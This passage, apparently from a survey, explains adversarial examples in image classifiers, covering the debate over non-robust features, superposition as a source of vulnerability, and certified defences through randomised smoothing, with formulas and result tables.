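Suppose a classifier takes two measurements of each picture, one coarse and one fine. The coarse one averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The fine one averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both averages are two standard deviations from zero, so the measurements predict the class equally well, and after scaling each has a usefulness of 0.89. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can lower the coarse measurement from 2 to 1.5, which reduces its usefulness to a robust usefulness of 0.67. The same budget can lower the fine measurement from 0.2 to −0.3, which gives it a robust usefulness of −1.34, so it now indicates the wrong class.

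If the two measurements vary independently, the best classifier uses both and is right 99.8% of the time, while one that uses only the coarse measurement is right 97.7% of the time. Under attack, accuracy falls to 23% for the classifier that uses both and 93% for the one that uses only the coarse measurement. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it favours the classifier that uses both, even though it is far easier to fool.

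Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for tasks of this type in general, vulnerability arises because the attacker's norm measures a step the same way in every direction, while a small step changes the classifier's output much more in directions where the data hardly vary. This explanation resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new pictures instead of resulting from overfitting.

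### Random labels and shifted labels

The relabelling experiment has five steps.

1. Train an ordinary network, here a ResNet-50.
2. Choose a target class t for each training picture.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network output t, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.
4. Save the altered picture with the label t.
5. Train a new network on the saved pictures only, and test it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

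In one version, t is random. In the other, t is always the next class on the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

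Restricted ImageNet combines 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine groups, such as "dog" and "bird". The groups are very unequal, with 118 of the classes in "dog", so the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.

With random labels, what a person sees in a picture is almost useless for predicting its label, since a dog is as likely to be labelled "ship" as "cat". Only the perturbation links the picture to its label. If perturbations were just quirks of the first network, the new network would learn those quirks and do badly on ordinary pictures.

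However, a perturbation can also change robust features a little. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can shift by 0.1. Random labelling removes any connection between this feature and the label, but the attack then creates a faint one. The feature averages +0.1 in pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 in those labelled "dog", and a network could learn from the difference.

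Shifted labels prevent this. If every dog is labelled "cat", the attack raises the feature only from −1 to −0.9, so a network that relied on it would learn to call dogs cats and would fail the test. To succeed, the network has to rely on fragile patterns, even though the visible content also predicts the training labels. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, the network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label, which went with the visible content in training, 16.2% of the time.

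Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features could contribute by training a linear classifier on each altered set using only ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-label set but 6.81% from the shifted set, which is worse than guessing. Robust features may therefore explain some of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-label set, but there is no sign that they explain the 43.7% from the shifted set.

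Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment using an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations. With shifted labels, the new network gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. Their account predicts this, because perturbations made with a network that doesn't depend on fragile patterns should add few of those patterns to a picture.

### Removing the fragile patterns

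A companion experiment tried to build a training set without non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and recorded g(x), the list of numbers from which its last layer chooses a class. For each training picture x, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it by gradient descent to

minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

The picture x_r gets x's label. It contains the features that the robust network uses to recognise x. Its other patterns should stay roughly as they were in the unrelated picture, so they should no longer predict the label. A control set was made in the same way with an ordinary network. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under ℓ2 attacks.

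| Training | Unaltered | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures made with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures made with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training on modified images produced a partly robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. But the network was much less robust than an adversarially trained one, and later tests suggested it was weaker still. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication with 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255,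 where adversarial training kept 61.6%.

Li and colleagues concluded that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues argue instead that the fragile patterns were never fully removed. When they used the partly robust network to generate another set of pictures, the results looked like those made with an ordinary network. The partly robust network had apparently found fragile patterns in pictures meant to contain only robust ones.

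### Why networks share a weakness

If fragile patterns come from the data, networks trained separately on similar data should find many of the same ones. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on shifted-label pictures made with a ResNet-50. They also trained each design in the ordinary way and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The designs that were fooled most often were also the ones that learned most from the shifted-label pictures. The relation also held for targeted attacks. Five designs is a small sample, though, and a design similar to ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason.

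Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Training a network to predict labels does not favour ears or a tail over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. Only people regard the texture as meaningless. This helps explain why different networks make the same mistakes, which the linear account explained only in part. The two accounts are compatible.

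Theorists have reproduced parts of the argument in simplified settings. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* shows that, for a network with one hidden layer trained on mutually perpendicular examples, even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes to learn from. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) studied data with sparse robust features and dense fragile ones. They proved that a two-layer network mainly learns the fragile features in ordinary training, and that adversarial training suppresses them. The proof assumes that the data contain both types of feature, so it can't show that photographs contain them.

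Medical images seem to contain fragile patterns too. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. Accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Robust features may account for some of this accuracy, because the labels were random.

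They also found that the patterns help only when new images resemble the training images. On ordinary tissue slides, a normally trained network was 88.55% accurate and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. On slides altered by blur, noise and similar changes, the normally trained network's accuracy was 24.89% and the adversarially trained one's was 45.78%.

Fragile patterns may sometimes mislead a network even on unaltered pictures. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 2,140 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified and a robust one got right. The reverse was true of 5,002. Removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network on 31.8% of the 2,140. This figure probably overstates the effect, because they had selected pictures that the network got wrong, and almost any change would have corrected some of them.

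### Perturbations that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six replies to the paper, together with answers from Ilyas's team. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that don't contain useful features. To fool a network f, he also used ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, of the same design but with different random starts, and followed the gradient to

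minimise L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

The first term makes f output the wrong label t, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the true label y. This makes the attack less likely to use any pattern the networks share. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. The last two columns show how often the newly trained network gave the true label and the shifted label on ordinary test pictures.

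| Attack | Fools f | Fools a fresh network | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled f almost every time but hardly ever transferred, and a network trained on them learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels. Unlike in the original experiment, a network trained on examples made with ordinary PGD and an ℓ∞ budget also followed the visible content more often than the fragile patterns. Which of the two a network relies on more therefore depends on the details of the attack and the training.

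Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise without any fragile patterns in the data. He trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier would withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. The network fitted nearly all the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. It had been robust after one pass through the data, before it fitted the wrong labels.

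His third objection was to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on all real pictures but behaves differently on altered ones. Every data set therefore has non-robust features by this definition, and finding them reveals nothing about the data. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition needs to be more precise. But they argue that their experiments show more than it requires, because artificial features like these wouldn't let a network trained on shifted labels classify ordinary pictures.

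Ilyas and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They had claimed that fixing "bugs" such as overfitting would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, since the fragile but useful patterns would remain. They added that models learned nothing from perturbations that don't transfer, as their account of transfer predicts. Nakkiran's result refutes the literal reading of their paper's title, but not the relabelling result.

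Crawford and colleagues later estimated how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the copies' combined output. If the output hardly changed, the perturbation was probably exploiting a quirk of the one network. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of successful perturbations changed the output by less than a tenth of its usual difference between pictures of the two classes. At the standard budget of 8/255, 0.2% did, so PGD at that budget almost always uses patterns that the copies share.

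They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if they change slightly. At 3/255, it reduced the share of quirks from about 40% to 16%. But the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the shared patterns stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. This supports the 2019 claim that removing bugs leaves the other weakness in place.

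### Information from the labelling network

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the perturbations aren't needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and had it label the training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it labelled wrongly, without altering them. A new network trained only on these pictures, with those wrong labels, was 49.7% accurate on the ordinary test set.

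Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled pictures recognised 91.04% of real digits. He concluded that wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the relabelling experiment is an indirect form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

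Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network can learn that association from the mistake, and it helps on the test set because frogs often do appear against green. Copying the first network's patterns wouldn't help if they didn't work on new pictures. Engstrom and colleagues also noted that the labels in Nakkiran's set match the attacked network's outputs just as closely, yet training on that set failed.

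The answer is convincing about Nakkiran's set, which shows that copying a network's labels isn't always enough. But Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence of fragile patterns, because a network can also learn from something plainly visible, such as a green background. The case for fragile patterns depends on the perturbations being small and on the control with shifted labels.

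### Other ways of learning

Crawford and colleagues compared copies with the same design, training method and data, so the patterns the copies shared may depend on more than the data. Li and colleagues tested this with three methods that learn from pictures without labels: matching different versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained networks with each method on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear classifier to what the networks had learned.

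Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy from ordinary pictures. Across the three methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust pictures and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between different model designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular way of learning, not "real" features.

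This limits the explanation of transfer, because two networks trained on similar data may not share a weakness if they learned different tasks. It doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, which was about predicting labels. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed for similar differences between networks in 2019, when they wrote that some might not learn every useful pattern in the data.

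Fragile patterns can also be related to what people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network may respond strongly to a few such details, and an attacker can alter them without changing the animal as a whole.

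## Networks that store more features than they have dimensions

A pattern's fragility may depend on how the network stores it as well as on the data. Networks seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then have to share dimensions, so changing one disturbs the readings of others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small classifiers in which they could control this sharing (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2026, first posted in October 2025). All 1,000 attacks failed when every class had its own dimension, but attacks succeeded when classes had to share, and a short formula predicted the perturbations. The evidence from real image classifiers is less clear.

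### Three features in a plane

A layer with two units holds two numbers, so its state is a point in a plane. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, and a third must overlap with at least one of them. Take

v₁ = (1, 0)  v₂ = (0, 1)  v₃ = (0.71, −0.71)

To store a set of features, the network multiplies each direction by the amount of its feature and adds up the results. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the total with that feature's direction. With 0.4 of feature 1, 0.5 of feature 2 and none of feature 3, the layer holds (0.4, 0.5), and the reading of feature 3 is

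0.4 × 0.71 − 0.5 × 0.71 = −0.07

although the true amount is zero. In general, if every direction has a length of 1 and aᵢ is the amount of feature i, the reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is the interference from all the other features.

Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that most are zero on any one input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress and rebuild lists of sparse features. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions, and a ReLU removed most of the small false readings. But an attacker can add a little of many features at once, choosing the signs so that the interference adds up. The networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues were still "hesitant to speculate" about how much of the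 problem in practice comes from superposition.

### The best attack on a narrow layer

In Stevinson and colleagues' task, each input value lies between 0 and 1 and counts as evidence for one class. The right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network linearly compresses the input into m numbers, then linearly computes k class scores from them, where m is smaller than k. Unlike with photographs, the researchers can recalculate the right answer after an attack, so they don't need a norm to stand in for human judgment. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the right answer.

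Let vᵢ be the direction in which the network stores input i, and w_c the direction along which it reads the score of class c. To make class t overtake class s, an attacker has to raise the gap between their scores. If the layer holds h, this gap is h · (w_t − w_s). A perturbation δ adds δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + … to h, so the gap rises by

δ₁ [v₁ · (w_t − w_s)] + δ₂ [v₂ · (w_t − w_s)] + …

This is the dot product of δ with a fixed list of numbers. Under an ℓ2 budget it is largest when δ is proportional to that list:

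δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

The attacker should therefore change each input in proportion to its overlap with the decision direction, w_t − w_s, because that overlap is the rate at which the gap changes with that input. Changing an input stored at right angles to that direction would waste part of the budget because it would not affect the gap.

Suppose each of the three features above is the evidence for one class, and the network reads each class's score along the direction in which it stores that evidence, as the trained networks roughly did. Class 2 is the right answer, with evidence of 0.5, against 0.4 for class 1 and 0 for class 3. For an attack towards class 1, the decision direction is (1, −1), and its overlaps with the three feature directions are 1, −1 and 1.41. With a budget of 0.06, the best changes to the three features are +0.03, −0.03 and +0.042.

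| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Score before | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Evidence after | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Score after | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Class 2 still has the most evidence, but class 1 now has the highest score. The largest change is to the evidence for class 3, which doesn't affect whether class 1 or class 2 is right. If all three directions were at right angles, which requires three dimensions, each score would equal its evidence, and no attack could change the network's answer without also changing the right answer.

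The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. If v₃ were (0.71, 0.71), it would overlap equally with the directions of classes 1 and 2, so the best attack on the gap between those classes would not change the third input.

### Changing the amount of superposition

PGD found almost exactly the perturbations that the formula predicts. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about zero.

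This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the input gradient of the gap between two scores, and PGD follows nearly the same gradient whether or not the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

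Varying the amount of superposition is a better test. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Dimensions in the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

When the networks had one class per dimension, they learned directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed. The robust accuracies in that setting are still below 100%, probably because they also count errors that don't meet the strict definition of a successful attack. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

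### Why the same attack fools two networks

The best attack depends only on the dot products between a network's feature directions. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change those products, so two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attack.

Stevinson and colleagues changed the training data to control how similarly different networks arranged the classes. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts placed seven classes at different angles in a plane, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs that tended to occur together, the networks put the classes in each pair at right angles, which reduces interference between them, and 33% transferred. In the third data set, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together. Almost all the networks learned the same order, and 98%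 of attacks transferred.

Rotation may also explain a result in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), which tested attacks that alter a classifier's internal numbers directly instead of the image's pixels. These attacks worked as well as ordinary ones on the network they were made for but didn't transfer to other networks. Two networks with rotated copies of the same arrangement need different internal changes, even though the same change to the pixels fools both.

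This account of transfer is compatible with the one based on fragile patterns, since both start from similar training data, and it adds a reason why that data might lead separate networks to the same weakness. However, features in real data may not be arranged as simply as in the toy task. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) had networks compress lists of the words in internet texts, and found that features with related meanings formed clusters instead of spreading out to limit interference.

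### Vision transformers with and without the narrow layer

Researchers don't know most of the features inside an image classifier, but its last layer has one known direction per class. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow linear layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. They then made PGD examples with a budget of 2/255. For each example, they compared how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score with how much that class's direction overlaps with the decision direction. They left out the original and target classes, which would match in any case.

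In one example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as predicted from the overlaps. The table shows the average correlation between the two lists, with accuracies from a companion test.

| Width of the layer | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
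| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The pattern can also appear without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained ordinary vision transformers with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the 384-dimensional representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong regularisation can therefore squeeze the classes together much as a narrow layer does.

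Part of the correlation is expected because both lists come from dot products with the same class directions, and in a layer of only two dimensions the lists can't differ much. The results show how an attack shifts activations in a crowded layer, but they don't establish that crowding makes the attack possible.

In the toy task, giving each class its own dimension stopped every attack, but here it raised robust accuracy by only about two points, and the network still misclassified 86% of the attacked pictures. Of the pictures classified correctly before the attack, the network with the widest layer still got about 15% right afterward, and the one with the narrowest got 20%. Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability isn't just a result of lower capacity, because widening the layer raised accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures from 50.2% to 77.2% but barely changed robust accuracy.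 That is reasonable, but the nearly constant robust accuracy is also evidence that crowded class directions aren't this network's main weakness. Overlap between features in earlier layers might still be responsible.

The explanation of transfer also has a gap. Vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 arranged the ten classes in similar ways whatever their random starting weights, with cats near dogs, for example. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, the order of the classes varied from run to run, even though accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%. If shared class arrangements were the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between such networks, but the transfer rates of 5% to 98% come only from the toy task.

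### Could superposition be the main cause?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then rebuild them. Networks trained on sparser features store more of them, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition indirectly by varying sparsity. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

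A test of the reverse effect found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks compared, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Robust networks were often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would predict, so how the features are arranged probably matters too.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this with fragile patterns. Elimadi gave similar toy networks 30 large features and 70 small ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 small features, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. But the task made this outcome very likely, because the small features never exceeded 0.2, while the attack's ℓ2 budget was about 0.9 or more, enough to overwhelm any of them.

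To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activity more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean pictures in the last stage of the network, though FGSM examples activated hardly any more.

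Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) got a different answer in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread among them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced this number by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. In smaller networks, adversarial training tended to raise the number when the task was easy for the network's size and lower it when the task was hard. Bereska and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't always require less superposition. Their count also depends on how well the autoencoder finds the network's features, so neither study settles what happens in real networks.

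The toy experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim that it is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. The proofs for networks with random weights support their caution, because a short gradient step changes these networks' answers even though they have learned no features.

Gorton and Lewis go further, arguing that superposition could explain every major property of adversarial examples. On their account, the relabelling results would arise because perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features. If they are right, a network can become more robust only by giving up some of the features it stores. But explaining a result afterwards is weaker evidence than predicting it, and they acknowledge that they relied on a proxy and couldn't control superposition in a real model. Widening a layer also gives the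 network more capacity, so it wouldn't isolate the effect of superposition. A decisive experiment would change the overlap between features in a real classifier while keeping its size and task the same, then measure its robustness.

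## Classifying noisy copies: a defence with a proof, and its limits

A certified defence proves, for a given picture, that no perturbation within some radius changes the classifier's answer. Its certified accuracy at that radius is the share of test pictures it both classifies correctly and can certify. This is a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas testing with attacks gives an upper limit.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer, as in a vote. It was the first defence with a proof to work on ImageNet. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it, but the size of change they proved it could withstand was smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest size that can be proved from the vote counts, and certified 49% of ImageNet pictures against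 every change with an ℓ2 length below 0.5.

### From a vote to a radius

Smoothing adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the picture and finds the class that any given classifier f is most likely to return. That class is A, with probability p_A, and the runner-up is B, with probability p_B.

Adding a perturbation δ to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The number of votes A loses depends on where in the cloud f outputs A. Nobody can work that out for a large network, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement. Moving the cloud makes points further in the direction of δ more likely and points further back less likely. A therefore loses the most votes if f outputs A only for the points furthest back, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

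In that case only the position along δ matters, and in any single direction the cloud is an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The boundary of A's region lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre, and the attack moves the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards it. After the attack,

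probability of A ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

probability of B ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ )

A stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger than the second, which means as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. The inverse normal values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. A perturbation of length 0.5 could lower A's share of the votes to 90.8%, and one of length 1.16 could lower it to half. An attacker who spreads a length of 1.16 evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture can change each value by only 0.76 of a step on the 255-step brightness scale. The noise has a length of about 0.5 × √150,528 = 194, which is 167 times the radius.

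The proof holds for any f, whether or not it has a usable gradient. The formula can't be improved without more information about f, because for any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed answer changes under that perturbation.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues base the certificate on a sample of noisy copies. They first classify 100 copies to guess the winning class. They then classify 100,000 new copies, count how many receive that class, and compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. For p_B they use one minus this bound, which simplifies the formula for the radius to σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

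If σ = 0.5 and the model assigns class A to 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.989. The certified radius is then 1.145, close to the 1.163 it would be if p_A were known to be exactly 0.99. With only 100 copies, 99 of them assigned to A, the bound would be 0.911 and the radius 0.67.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies the bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. For 10,000 copies the radius is 3.20σ. A classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25 therefore can't certify a radius of 1 from 100,000 copies, however good it is.

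Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction needs far fewer noisy copies, and classifying 100 took 0.15 seconds, though the classifier then abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can make the classifier abstain, rather than give a wrong answer, with a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops guarantees without sampling, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing where security is critical.

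### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Adding more noise lets the classifier certify larger radii but lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. In the 2019 tests, a classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25 got 67% of unaltered pictures right and certified 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44%, but the classifier could certify 12% at radius 3. Both classifiers had to be trained on noisy pictures, because a network trained only on clean pictures misclassifies noisy ones.

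*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided this retraining by placing a denoising network before an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the two networks together count as one base classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise over many steps, but a single step worked better here because repeated steps produced sharper pictures with added details that were not in the original. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1% without any new training. At radius 3 it was 13.1%, below the 23.4% reached by an earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suggest that under heavy noise the diffusion model adds features of the wrong class.

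*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes. The method takes a gradient step on the noise to make it harder for the denoiser and classifier together to handle, then trains the classifier on the results. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) replaces the denoiser and classifier with a single network, rRCM, that learns similar representations for a picture and its noisy copies. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures certified at each radius, using the best noise level for that radius.

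| Method | Pictures tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| rRCM, 2025 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest figures but the smallest sample, so each picture counts for one percentage point. In the same test, the 2022 method with a fine-tuned classifier was only one to seven points behind.

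No single classifier achieves a whole row of the table, because each radius has its own best noise level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level vary from picture to picture. The proof requires the same noise level throughout the certified region, so a second smoothed network chooses it, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. The resulting ImageNet classifier certified 60.6%, 48.0%, 33.6% and 17.0% at radii from 0.5 to 2. In the same test, a fixed noise level of σ = 0.5 did slightly better at the first three radii (64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%) but certified nothing at radius 2.

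Two papers from May 2026 don't improve on these figures. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* reports 32.7% at radius 1.5 and 24.8% at radius 2. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* scores lower than the diffusion methods on ImageNet but runs 9 to 12 times faster. Speed matters because one diffusion method in the rRCM comparison took 52 minutes to certify a single picture, while the best version of rRCM took 1 minute 41 seconds.

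### Why the guarantee is weak against ℓ∞ changes

A change of ε to each of d values has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of up to R/√d.

For an ImageNet picture, √d is 388, so a radius of 0.5 allows a change of a third of a brightness step per value if the change is spread evenly. The one-step change that turned the panda into a gibbon can have a length of 1.52. The standard ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows a length of 6.09, about twice the largest radius in the table. Certifying a radius of 6.09 with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 1.6, so the typical noise on each value would exceed the whole range from black to full brightness.

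On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, and Sun and colleagues certify 8.83% of pictures at radius 1.75. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28% accuracy under attack with the same ℓ∞ budget. Smoothing would need to certify a far larger radius to prove anything close to that.

If σ stays fixed, the guarantee per value weakens as pictures get larger, since doubling the height and width doubles √d. But larger pictures can also tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise, so a classifier that does this first can use twice the σ and certify twice the radius, which keeps the guarantee per value the same. With Gaussian noise, the vote alone can never certify more than an ℓ2 ball, but they suspect that other kinds of noise could give natural guarantees for other norms.

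### The same formula as a limit

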